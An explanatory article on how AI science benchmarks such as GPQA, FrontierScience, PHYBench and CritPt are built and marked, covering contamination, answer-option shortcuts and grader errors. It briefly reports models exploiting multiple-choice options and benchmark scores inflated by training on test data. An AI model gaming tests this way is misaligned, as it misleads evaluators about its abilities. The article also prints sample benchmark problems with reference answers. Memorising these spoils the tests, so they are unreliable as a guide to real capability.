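# Testing AI on Hard Science Problems: Olympiad-Style Short Answers and Graded Research Subtasks

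## Why science benchmarks moved beyond multiple choice

A science benchmark is a standard exam for AI models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give each new language model the same questions in physics, chemistry and biology and publish the percentage it gets right, so readers can compare it with older models, rival models and sometimes human experts. For years most of these exams were multiple choice. The harder ones now tend to take one of two other forms. Some set self-contained problems for which the model must produce one checkable answer, such as a number or a formula, as in the international science olympiads. Others give the model a bounded task from a research project, and a marker awards points against an expert's list of criteria.

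### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has questions, reference answers (those its writers hold to be correct), a marking procedure and a summary score. GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark that became a standard test after its release in November 2023, has all four in their simplest form. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a firm that tests other companies' models, includes a typical question. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the model must pick the energy difference that would let a physicist clearly tell them apart: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with "The correct answer is" and a letter. A short program finds that phrase and compares the letter with the reference answer, ignoring the reasoning. The summary score is the share of questions where the letters match.

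Even with a procedure this simple, testers make choices that change the score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, gives no points for a GPQA answer that departs from the required format, so a model with sloppy formatting can score below the 25% expected from random guessing. The handling of refusals can matter far more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety filters that block some requests about biology and chemistry, and testers can choose to have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer those instead. Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA with that option on and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Opus 4.8 had correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

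A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers often take several attempts (k) per question. The summary score can then be ambiguous, because there are two common ways to combine the attempts. Mean@k is the share of the k attempts that are correct, averaged over all questions. Pass@k is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Suppose a model attempts four questions four times each, and gets the first right four times, the second twice, the third once and the fourth never. Mean@4 is (4/4 + 2/4 + 1/4 + 0/4) ÷ 4, or about 44%. Pass@4 is 75%, since the model solved three of the four questions at least once.

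Mean@k estimates how often someone who asks once will get a right answer, and extra attempts only make the estimate steadier. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right, so it tends to climb as k grows. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for that model, reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software. Pass@k is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep the good one. It is nearly useless on a four-option exam, because a model that guessed blindly would have an expected pass@10 of 94%.

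### GPQA, from 39% to 96%

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Experts with PhD-level training wrote the questions so that clever non-experts would mostly fail even with a search engine. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the results page of another independent testing firm, reports scores of 34% for skilled non-experts with web access and 65% for experts. Testers usually run the Diamond subset, which has 198 questions that the expert checkers answered correctly and that no more than one in three non-experts got right.

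Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *FrontierScience* that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA was released and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. They put the expert baseline at 70%, slightly above Artificial Analysis' figure. Much of the improvement came in a single year. Epoch AI reports 49% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 60% for o1-mini a month later and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. Both o1-mini and Grok 4 are reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The top score at Artificial Analysis is now 96.3%, from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports 96.0% for the model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for its competitors.

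At scores this high, the test no longer separates the best models, which researchers call saturation. In Vals AI's final table, dated 1 September 2026, the first model has 95.45% and the tenth 93.18%, a gap of four or five questions out of 198. If we treat those questions as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so much of the ranking at the top could be luck. A model far better at science than GPT-6 Astra could answer only about seven more questions correctly, and fewer if some of the reference answers are wrong. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it. In its June 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gave a score of 94.1% for Mythos 5, called GPQA Diamond saturated and said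 that it planned to stop reporting it.

A second reason to distrust an old test is that models may have seen it in training. GPQA is public, and developers train their models on large amounts of text from the web. If that text includes a benchmark's questions or answers, the benchmark is contaminated, and a model may recall answers that it seems to have reasoned out. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) attributes rising benchmark scores partly to real improvement and partly to training on the benchmarks themselves. A GPQA score alone cannot separate these two causes.

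Contamination is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though. GPT-6 Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240, and no training text contained that result. This is a result in mathematics, so it is little evidence about chemistry. Benchmark designers usually check for contamination by keeping some questions secret. If a model does markedly better on the public questions than on secret ones of equal difficulty, the public ones were probably in its training data.

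### What four options hide

The question about the two quantum states can be solved by calculation. A state that lasts for a time τ has an energy spread of roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For the shorter-lived state, the spread is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and 10⁻⁴ is the only option above it. But a test-taker who remembers only that bigger gaps are easier to see will also pick that option, as will about a quarter of those who guess. Graders see only the chosen letter, so they can't tell which test-takers worked out the answer.

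Blind guessing is easy to correct for. A model that solves a share p of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest should score p + (1 − p)/4. On that assumption, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA means it could solve about 19% of the questions, and the experts' 70% corresponds to 60%. However, this correction does not account for models using the answer options as evidence, which they can sometimes do without seeing the question.

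*BenchMarker* (2026), a paper on a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which a model sees only the answer options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also work out that the other three are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for that reason. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that current reasoning models still do surprisingly well from the options alone, sometimes through shallow cues and sometimes through this kind of inference. High accuracy without the question is therefore a sign that a test may be flawed, but someone has to read the model's reasoning to tell whether the problem is serious.

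Multiple-choice options can give away the answer even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the correct option with the question removed. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options, where chance gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where chance gives 10%. A language model had written MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, so adding them made the shortcut more effective. GPQA's design included explicit measures against this kind of cue. SuperGPQA, a later attempt to expand GPQA with a language model's help, was less resistant to the shortcut, which scored 34% where chance gives 10%.

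Careful option-writing does not settle the matter, because a model that sees both the question and the options can still work backwards. Raman and colleagues compared the formats directly, running 27 models on 15 benchmarks, GPQA Diamond among them, with and without options. Their measure of the benefit, for a four-option test, is

E = (accuracy with options − 1/4) − 3/4 × (accuracy without options).

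Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly when it must write its own answers. If it is given four options and guesses blindly on the rest, it should score 70%. If it scores 80%, then E is 0.10, meaning that ten correct answers per hundred questions depend on seeing the options, beyond what guessing explains. Large reasoning models tended to do significantly better when they could see the options while reasoning, which made multiple choice less trustworthy for the kind of model that saturated GPQA. The format remained a good proxy for performance elsewhere when models did all their reasoning before seeing the options.

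The obvious remedy is to remove the answer options, but free answers have always been harder to mark because a simple program may not recognise that "0.5 m/s" and "half a metre per second" are the same. Chandak and colleagues had one model answer without options and a second model compare its answer with the reference answer. They tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and scored each marking method by its agreement with a reliable rule-based checker, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A very small comparing model scored 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave credit for problems that the model could not solve without the options. On GPQA Diamond, where the researchers marked answers by hand, recent comparing models agreed with humans about as well as humans agreed with each other.

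### Olympiad problems and FrontierScience

Once free-form answers became easy to mark, benchmark authors needed hard problems that end in one short answer. Science olympiads have produced such problems for decades. The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), the International Chemistry Olympiad (IChO) and the International Biology Olympiad (IBO) are yearly contests in which secondary-school students from national teams take theoretical and practical exams. A theory problem typically describes an unfamiliar situation and supplies data, and the contestant has to work out how to connect them. In physics this usually requires a derivation, while biology relies more on interpreting experiments.

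An Olympiad-style chemistry problem from Wang and colleagues asks for the structures of five unknown compounds in a chain of reactions. The first has a molar mass of 96.08 g/mol and can be made from five-carbon sugars, which suggests furfural. The solver then has to work out what it becomes in reactions with bromine, potassium nitrite and nitrating acid, using a given molar mass or molecular formula to check each step. An early mistake tends to make later answers wrong, and the solver has no list of options that might reveal it.

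Past olympiad papers are public, so a benchmark that reuses them has the same contamination problem. OpenAI commissioned new problems instead for FrontierScience, which *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced on 16 December 2025. Its Olympiad set has 100 public short-answer problems written by former medallists and team coaches. Its Research set has 60 public research subtasks written by scientists, each graded against a 10-point list of criteria, and an answer needs at least 7 points to count as solved. OpenAI chose these from more than 500 Olympiad questions and more than 200 Research questions, and holds back the rest to track contamination. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the nine models in the first results, with 77% on the Olympiad set, averaged over 20 trials, and 25% on the Research set, averaged over 30 (both versions of mean@k).

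### Models and agents

These scores come from models that received a question, reasoned about it and answered once. OpenAI ran them without browsing. An agent, by contrast, works through software called a harness, which gives the model tools such as web search, files and a code interpreter. The model requests an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times.

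The same model can score differently with and without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with web search and code execution. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. The newer model was therefore 2.2 points ahead without tools but 0.2 points behind with them.

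Web search creates a second contamination risk, since an agent can find a benchmark's answers online during the test. Anthropic (2026) blocked websites known to discuss Humanity's Last Exam, had another model check every transcript for signs of retrieved answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Testers would need similar precautions for FrontierScience if they gave agents access to the open web. Its public questions are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models that is the first entry on Anthropic's blocklist.

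## Olympiad-style short-answer problems: how they are written and marked

A short-answer problem asks for a single number, formula, chemical structure or phrase. Real olympiad problems have several parts that build on one another, and examiners give points for correct steps even when the final result is wrong. In one problem about a soap bubble, contestants relate the air inside the bubble to the air outside, then calculate how warm the inner air must be for the bubble to float. Later they calculate how fast an updraught must blow to stop the bubble from falling after the air inside has cooled. A contestant who makes an early mistake can still earn most of the points. In a short-answer benchmark, each of these questions is a separate item, and a model's answer is usually marked only as right or wrong.

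### Collected problems and commissioned ones

The easiest way to get such problems is to take them from old contest papers. *OlympiadBench* (2024) collected 8,476 this way in English and Chinese, 6,142 in mathematics and 2,334 in physics. Every problem came with a worked solution, and 57% included images. *PhysElite* (2026), a paper on a newer olympiad physics benchmark, objects that the collection comes entirely from public contest archives, which raises the risk of contamination.

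Splitting exam papers into separate items also introduces mistakes. In *PHYBench*, which presents a benchmark of 500 newly written physics problems, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 36 OlympiadBench physics problems whose answers are formulas. They judged 14 questionable because of ambiguous wording or badly extracted answers, and they describe two in detail. One is the soap bubble problem. The item about the updraught asks for an answer in terms of five named quantities, but the reference answer has an extra term containing three others, including the surface tension. Models used only the five quantities and were marked wrong. The other problem asks for the power radiated by a circling charge. The official solution starts by assuming that the answer has the form a^α q^β c^γ ε₀^δ, then solves for the exponents. The recorded reference answer is the assumed form with the exponents still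 unknown, so no correct answer could match it.

Wang and colleagues worked with 42 olympiad medallists and coaches on the new problems in FrontierScience. Together, the group had won 108 olympiad medals, including 45 golds. Writers could start from a known idea but had to put it in a new setting or combine it with something else. They submitted each problem with a full solution and a note on what had inspired it.

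Most of the writing rules are meant to ensure that each problem has exactly one correct expression and that a marker can recognise it. Writers must state every assumption, define every variable in the final answer, and fix directions and signs. They should ask for "E, the energy" rather than just "the energy", so that everyone's formula starts with the same symbol. If the answer has a unit, they must give its name and abbreviation. Typesetting also matters, because "sin" typed without the LaTeX command for the sine function appears as the product of three variables, s, i and n.

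The answer is supposed to be a single number or expression, though OpenAI applies this loosely. The chemistry problem with five unknown compounds requires five structures. Since an answer must match fully, a response with one wrong structure presumably gets no marks.

A second expert then checks the problem, the answer and the solution. If the writer and reviewer disagree, they reach a consensus or drop the problem, and a group of experts finally reviews the whole set. But no outsiders tried the FrontierScience problems. For PHYBench, Qiu and colleagues had 81 physics students at Peking University try eight problems each and report anything unclear, and afterwards kept 500 of 757 problems. The students got 61.9% right. FrontierScience has no such human score, so the claim that its problems are at least as hard as an international olympiad's is based on the judgement of writers and reviewers,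 and on the failure of OpenAI's own models to solve the drafts.

There are fewer problems in biology than in physics or chemistry because, Wang and colleagues explain, it is harder to write biology questions that end in a checkable number or expression. The choice of writers may also have contributed, since none of the five contests they list for their medallists is a biology olympiad.

The sample biology problem shows the difficulty, because its correct answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers treat human cells with a drug that inhibits topoisomerase I, an enzyme that relieves twists in DNA, and the RNA of a certain gene comes out 300 bases shorter than the genome predicts. When they add a second drug, trichostatin A, most of the RNA has the predicted length. The solver must say what mainly drives the change in splicing, the step in which a cell cuts pieces out of its RNA. This requires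 knowing that the first drug slows RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, while the second loosens the packaging of the DNA and lets the enzyme move faster. The reference answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate".

### A physics problem worked through

In the sample physics problem, two masses, M₁ and M₂, lie on the x-axis of a rotating frame, a distance R apart, with their centre of mass at the origin. The solver must find the point on the axis with x < 0 where a third mass can stay at rest, and give it in terms of R and α = M₂/(M₁ + M₂), to first order in α. This approximation makes sense only if α is small, which means M₁ is much heavier than M₂.

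In units where R = 1 and G(M₁ + M₂) = 1, with G the gravitational constant, the heavy mass is 1 − α at x = −α and the light mass is α at x = 1 − α. The problem gives no value for the rotation rate Ω, so the solver has to see that the two masses can stay still in the rotating frame only if they orbit each other at that rate, which requires Ω² = G(M₁ + M₂)/R³ = 1.

Now put the third mass at x = −(1 + ε), where ε is small. Its distance is 1 + ε − α from the heavy mass and 2 + ε − α from the light one. Gravity pulls it towards the origin and the centrifugal force pushes it away, so at equilibrium

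(1 − α)/(1 + ε − α)² + α/(2 + ε − α)² = 1 + ε.

To first order, the heavy mass contributes (1 − α)(1 − 2ε + 2α) ≈ 1 + α − 2ε, and the light mass contributes α/4. This leaves

1 + α − 2ε + α/4 = 1 + ε,

so 3ε = 5α/4 and ε = 5α/12. With R restored, the answer is x = −R(1 + 5α/12), which agrees with the reference answer.

The algebra takes a few lines. The hard part is setting up the equation, and the final coefficient is a good sign of whether the solver did this correctly. Putting the heavy mass at the origin gives −1/4 instead of 5/12, forgetting the pull of the light mass gives 1/3, and leaving the light mass out of the rotation rate gives 3/4. A marker who sees only the final answer will catch all three errors.

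Qiu and colleagues found that models tended to go wrong at this stage too. They located the first mistake in each solution to 50 PHYBench problems by seven models from 2024 and 2025. Between 79% and 96% of first mistakes came after the model had interpreted the situation correctly. Few of these were algebra errors, and at least 87% introduced a wrong physical relation, such as assuming that angular momentum is conserved when a magnetic field exerts a torque.

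A correct final answer does not prove that the model derived it, though. The point in question is L3, one of the five Lagrange points, and its first-order position is a textbook result, so a model that recognises it can write down 5/12 from memory. This is possible even when the problem is newly written and the model has never seen its exact wording.

### Comparing answers by rule

A program that marks short answers has to find the final answer in the response and then decide whether it equals the reference answer, and errors occur at both steps. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) compares eight common mathematics checkers and lists their weaknesses. Some read the first answer in a response and others the last, and seven of the eight can fail on a set of solutions whose order doesn't matter. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a rule for the MATH benchmark that treats differently typeset versions of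 ½ as the same answer but ½ and 0.5 as different answers.

PHYBench has a more ambitious scheme, Expression Edit Distance. A program converts both formulas into trees, in which each number, variable, function and operation is a node, and simplifies them with SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. If the results are equivalent, the answer scores 100. Otherwise the program counts how many nodes it must insert, delete or change to turn the reference tree into the model's, with a discount for large missing or added pieces. It divides that count by the size of the reference tree to get r, and the score is

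60 − 100r if r is below 0.6, and 0 if it is above.

Two changes to a tree of ten nodes give r = 0.2 and a score of 40. This marking method restores some of the partial credit of a real olympiad and makes results steadier. Qiu and colleagues estimate that 500 problems marked this way separate models about as well as 1,500 marked right or wrong.

The scheme depends on the program being able to read the answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its audit of six physics benchmarks. Three identical balls of weight P touch one another on a smooth table, with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. The problem asks for the tension T in the rope. The top ball pushes each lower ball outwards with a horizontal force of P/(3√2), and the rope pulls each lower ball inwards with a force of √3T,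 so T = P/(3√6). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, gave this answer, but the program awarded it 0 out of 100. The reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same value with top and bottom multiplied by √6.

SymPy can easily show that the two are equal. PHYBench's program probably failed before comparing them, since it returns zero whenever formatting, conversion or calculation fails. Readers cannot tell from the final score whether a zero came from such a failure or from bad physics.

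### The FrontierScience judge

Wang and colleagues use GPT-5 at high reasoning effort to compare each attempted answer with the reference answer. The model receives the problem and both answers, with instructions to grade "strictly, but fairly", reason step by step and finish with a verdict of correct or incorrect. An attempt is correct if it fully matches the reference answer or is equivalent to it. The prompt's examples of equivalent answers include a rearranged formula, another name for the same compound, a unit conversion, and a number "within 1 decimal place rounding", such as 6.69 for 6.7.

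This approach handles many answers that a simple program cannot. The first compound in the chemistry sample is furan-2-carbaldehyde, which most chemists call furfural. In SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, it can be written as O=Cc1ccco1 or c1cc(oc1)C=O, among other forms. A competent judge should accept any of these names or strings.

The rounding rule is less satisfactory. Read literally, it allows the same absolute error whatever the size of the number. For 6.7, that error is less than 1%. For a length of 0.04 metres, any value from zero to just under 0.05 would match, because they all round to 0.0. If the problem asks for the same length in millimetres, the answer is 40 and the tolerance is about 0.1%. GPT-5 presumably would not accept zero metres. In that case it is applying a standard other than the written rule, and another judge might apply a different one.

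Other researchers use different judges. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) adapts the same prompt but leaves out the problem text and has each tested model judge its own answers. The paper acknowledges that a stronger outside judge could change the absolute scores. Without the problem text, the judge also lacks any instruction to keep only first-order terms or use a particular unit. Scores on FrontierScience-Olympiad are comparable only if they were marked the same way.

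### Three awkward answers

Suppose a model solves the equilibrium problem more precisely than the question requires. The α² term turns out to be zero, and the next correction gives

x = −R(1 + 5α/12 − 1127α³/20736).

This is a better approximation, but the question said to keep only the first two terms. A symbolic comparison marks the answer wrong because the expressions differ. Expression Edit Distance would probably also give zero, because the new term has about five nodes and the whole reference answer has only about eight. The FrontierScience judge should also reject it if it is strict, though many physicists would be more lenient.

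Ansari and colleagues found a real case of this kind in Humanity's Last Exam. The problem was to find the force between the ends of a polymer, and the reference answer was proportional to the extension. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a more general law, with an exponential factor that approaches 1 for small extensions, and then also gave the simple law. The benchmark's model judge marked it wrong. The physicist who reviewed the case considered the two answers the same because the question concerned small extensions. The case for giving the mark is stronger here than for the α³ answer, because the response included the simple law.

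A decimal coefficient, as in x = −R(1 + 0.417α), is a milder problem. PHYBench rejects decimal approximations by design. If the expression tree otherwise keeps its shape, changing one of its eight nodes gives a score of about 47, the same score as the wrong coefficient 7/12 would get. The FrontierScience judge should accept 0.417, but its prompt is unclear about whether the rounding rule applies to a coefficient inside a formula. If it does, 0.4 is acceptable, and so is the wrong coefficient 3/8, because it also rounds to 0.4.

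For the biology problem, a model might answer "how fast the polymerase moves along the gene". A symbolic checker cannot grade this answer. Fuzzy string matching, which measures how much text two answers share, would also be a poor guide here, although Wang and colleagues describe it as suitable for biology answers. "RNA polymerase termination rate" shares three of its four words with the reference answer but names a different process, while the correct paraphrase shares only one. The model judge should grade both correctly. It would have more trouble with "chromatin structure", which plausibly influences the enzyme's speed but isn't the speed itself, or with "transcription", which is true but vague. The prompt gives no guidance on how specific a phrase must be.

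### How often checkers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of three popular rule-based checkers. They collected 8,000 model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets, had GPT-4o label them, and confirmed on a sample that its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of a strong open model's correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset. On a set of general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of correct answers.

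These errors can make a score misleading. A model that solves 80% of the questions would score about 69% with a checker that accepts 86% of correct answers, and about 38% with one that accepts 47%. Huang and colleagues also found that checkers rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which would make the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is.

Some marking errors have trivial causes. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested models on word problems that gave the same quantities in different notations. Under a strict checker, the models' accuracy appeared to collapse, mostly because the checker could not read scientific notation with a multiplication sign. After this was fixed, accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.6%. Mistral Small 4, a model from the French company Mistral, still made 265 real errors in which its answer was off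 by an exact power of ten, mostly because it converted units incorrectly. A checker that was too lenient about units would have missed these errors. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of symbolic comparison in two other widely used frameworks and recommends using models as judges instead.

Model judges do well on easy comparisons. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses mathematics problems from the Korean university entrance exam, checked GPT-5's verdicts against fixed rules on 70,431 answers to problems with integer solutions. The two agreed 99.31% of the time. GPT-5 was more lenient than the rules in 351 of the disagreements and stricter in 132.

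Integers are about the easiest answers to compare, however. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test from 2,500 expert-labelled answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general knowledge. They favoured answers on which five models had disagreed, and included some that they had rewritten in an equivalent form. GPT-5 judged 84.9% correctly overall, with 89% in biology and 88% in chemistry but only 74.6% in physics, perhaps because two physics formulas can look very different and still be equal. Because the answers were chosen this way, the figures are a poor guide to the error rate on an ordinary benchmark, but they do show where errors are likely.

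The audit by Ansari and colleagues is closer to normal use. Physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed, and counted a grader error when the question and reference answer were sound and the model's answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Marking | Questions reviewed | Grader errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | Rules | 56 | 40 |
| PRISM-Physics | Rules | 74 | 48 |
| UGPhysics | Rules and a model judge | 22 | 3 |
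| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | Model judge | 98 | 4 |

Reviewers found 88 grader errors in 130 reviews of answers marked by rules alone, against 7 in 120 where a model judge took part. In one PRISM-Physics case, the two answers were practically identical, except that one wrote x(t) where the other wrote x, and used "approximately equal" signs for rounded numbers. The benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their marking, so the difference in errors may not be due to marking alone. The reviewers also looked only at rejected answers, so the counts exclude wrong answers that a lenient judge accepted.

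Wang and colleagues give no error rate for their judge on the Olympiad set. It is probably higher than the 0.7% disagreement on integers and well below the 25% error rate on physics answers that Zheng and colleagues chose because they were contentious. Combining a rule-based checker with a model judge may work better than using either alone. Huang and colleagues ran the checker first and asked a small model only about the answers the checker rejected. This recovered about 3 percentage points of the correct answers and kept precision above 98%. The choice of model matters, since one small judge accepted a meaningless symbol, such as a lone bracket, as correct 44% of the time.

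### What the format is good for

The main advantage of short answers is that they are quick to mark. The first results on the FrontierScience Olympiad set alone required marking 18,000 answers, which would be impractical for olympiad medallists to do by hand. Qiu and colleagues note that careful manual marking of whole solutions usually covers fewer than ten complex problems. Short answers are also fairly objective, since physicists who disagree about how much a derivation is worth will still agree on whether the coefficient is 5/12. Because the reference answer stays fixed, another laboratory using the same judge can repeat the test and expect a similar result.

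The obvious drawback is that nobody marks the reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents cases in olympiad mathematics where models reached the correct final answer through flawed steps. Qiu and colleagues found a related problem in physics when they asked models to continue a partial solution containing a deliberate mistake. Without a planted mistake, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got the right answer 97% of the time. With a wrong sign planted in the solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got it 95% of the time, but DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that models with the same score can differ widely in how well they detect mistakes.

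This objection is weaker for FrontierScience than for multiple-choice tests, because 5/12 is hard to reach by luck. It would matter more to someone who wanted to use the derivation itself, for example to adapt it to a case where the two masses are nearly equal and the first-order approximation fails.

The narrow range of questions is probably the bigger limitation. Every problem must have a single expression or phrase as its answer, which favours physics and chemistry over biology, and derivations over the interpretation of messy data. The writing rules exclude questions with no single reference answer, such as why a reaction failed or which experiment to run next. FrontierScience is also text-only, whereas more than half of OlympiadBench's problems came with images.

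## Research subtasks: what counts as one and how they are built

A research subtask is a bounded piece of a research project that is given to a model on its own, such as working out why a reaction failed or deciding which experiment to run next. It has to be harder than an exercise and leave more for the solver to decide, but it is smaller than a project because someone else has already chosen the question. It should also be work that a scientist would do, not a puzzle written only to defeat models.

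Finding the Lagrange point L3 to first order is an exercise. Estimating how much fuel a spacecraft would need to stay near L3 for ten years could be a subtask, because the solver must decide which planets' gravity matters and how precise the answer needs to be. Planning the whole mission is a project. Real benchmark tasks are harder to sort, and most benchmarks include some that fall near the boundary between an exercise and a subtask or between a subtask and a project.

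### FrontierScience-Research

Wang and colleagues had 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors write tasks in their own specialities for the Research set of FrontierScience. The public set has 20 tasks each in physics, chemistry and biology, so biology has an equal share, unlike in the Olympiad set.

At least two independent experts review each research subtask before a final group review, whereas an Olympiad problem needs only one independent reviewer. OpenAI added the extra check because the questions are open-ended and the marking is less precise. It also tested the drafts on its internal models and discarded or heavily changed any that a model scored well on. Wang and colleagues expect this selection to bias the benchmark against those models.

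It is unclear how long a task takes. According to the paper's main text, one takes at least three to five hours to complete, but according to the instructions to writers, three to five hours is the time needed to draft one. Nobody timed scientists solving the tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide to their size. The instructions also require writers to define all necessary background, notation and assumptions, which makes marking fairer but also makes the tasks more like exercises.

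The sample physics task is about waves in a plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions. The electrons circle the magnetic field lines at a frequency Ω and can be hotter along the field than across it. The solver must find how the frequency ω of a wave travelling across the field depends on its wavelength, keeping only the first two harmonics of Ω. They must then show that the result reduces to the known formula for a cold plasma and find the first temperature correction.

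Let ω_p be the frequency at which the electrons would oscillate without the magnetic field, and let μ measure the size of their orbits relative to the wavelength. With two harmonics, the condition for a wave is

1 = (ω_p²/μ) × [2Γ₁/(ω² − Ω²) + 8Γ₂/(ω² − 4Ω²)],

where Γ₁ and Γ₂ are known functions of μ. For small μ, they are approximately μ(1 − μ)/2 and μ²/8. In a cold plasma μ is zero, which leaves ω² = Ω² + ω_p², the standard result. Keeping terms proportional to μ gives

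ω² = Ω² + ω_p² − 3ω_p²Ω²μ/(3Ω² − ω_p²).

The task specifies that the cold-plasma frequency is below 2Ω. This keeps the last denominator positive, so heating the electrons lowers the wave's frequency.

This part of the task is close to an exercise. Plasma textbooks have covered these waves for decades, and each step could easily become a short-answer problem. The solver must choose only how the electrons' speeds are distributed, because the task gives their two temperatures but not the distribution. The equations above assume the usual bell-shaped distribution in each direction. The temperature difference has no effect here, because a wave moving exactly across the field depends only on the temperature across the field. It matters for another result that the marking criteria reward, the condition under which the difference makes waves grow.

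The sample chemistry task is more open. It concerns maleimide polyacetylene, a plastic that conducts electricity by carrying extra electrons. Chemists can help a polymer accept electrons by attaching groups that attract them, but these groups often twist the chain, which then conducts less well than a flat one. In this synthesis, chemists first make a soluble chain that does not conduct, then convert it to the final polymer with a mild base and an oxidant. The model must explain why they use two stages and a particular catalyst, how the conversion works under such mild conditions, how the structure produces the electrical properties, and why the approach matters.

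No single number or formula could answer these questions, so the task is clearly not a short-answer problem. It is less clear whether a scientist would do such a task during a project. The request for a "comprehensive chemical analysis" of a finished synthesis resembles an exam essay, and another chemistry sample, on modified dyes called phthalocyanines, has the same form. A chemist in the laboratory would more likely ask why a batch failed to convert. But researchers have to explain their mechanisms when they write up results, so the task is not artificial.

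### CritPt

CritPt also draws its tasks from research, but each has a definite answer that a program can check. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes 71 challenges and also breaks them down into 190 smaller questions called checkpoints. More than 50 physicists at 30 institutions wrote the problems, mostly on subjects related to their own publications. On average, a challenge took more than 40 hours of expert effort.

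CritPt's writers mainly changed a published result, applied a known method to a new system, or asked for an intermediate calculation that a paper had left out. They also drew on failed attempts and tedious calculations, which rarely appear in papers. This makes the challenges realistic. The size of each challenge is less clear, because Zhu and colleagues compare it both to an entry-level research project and to a warm-up exercise for a new graduate student. The second comparison seems closer, since every challenge comes with a full set-up, fixed conventions and one correct answer.

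The only challenge with a public solution is about detecting errors in a quantum computer, whose basic units, qubits, are easily disturbed. A simple code stores two logical qubits in four physical ones, so experimenters can detect some errors and discard those runs. Each two-qubit operation fails with probability p, in which case one of 15 possible errors occurs at random.

One checkpoint involves a circuit with two such operations and asks for the fidelity, which here is the probability that the four qubits end up in the intended state. Three of the 15 errors happen to leave this state unchanged, so each operation does damage with probability 12p/15 and the fidelity is (1 − 12p/15)². The next checkpoint asks for the fidelity of the logical qubits after experimenters discard every run with a detectable error. Damage now gets through only if both operations go wrong in matching ways, and the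 fidelity is

1 − (16p²/75)/(1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75).

If p is 1%, discarding the bad runs reduces the error from about 1.6% to 0.002%.

The full challenge adds a fifth qubit as a further check and uses five operations. Its answer contains a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials, with coefficients such as 32768/253125. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved both checkpoints in all five attempts. It never solved the full challenge without tools, but did so in four of five attempts with a code interpreter. Its failures without tools probably came from tracking the many combinations of errors, rather than from the physics. A single score would not show this, which is a good argument for checkpoints.

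The answer 32768/253125 is deliberately hard to guess. Values such as 0, 1/2 and π turn up so often in physics that a model can guess them without a derivation, so the writers chose quantities whose values are long decimals, large integers or complicated formulas. Where they could not avoid a yes/no question, they asked several related ones and required every answer to be right. The solutions to the other 70 challenges are private. A public server marks only complete sets of 70 answers and returns only the overall accuracy, so developers cannot easily use it to work out individual solutions.

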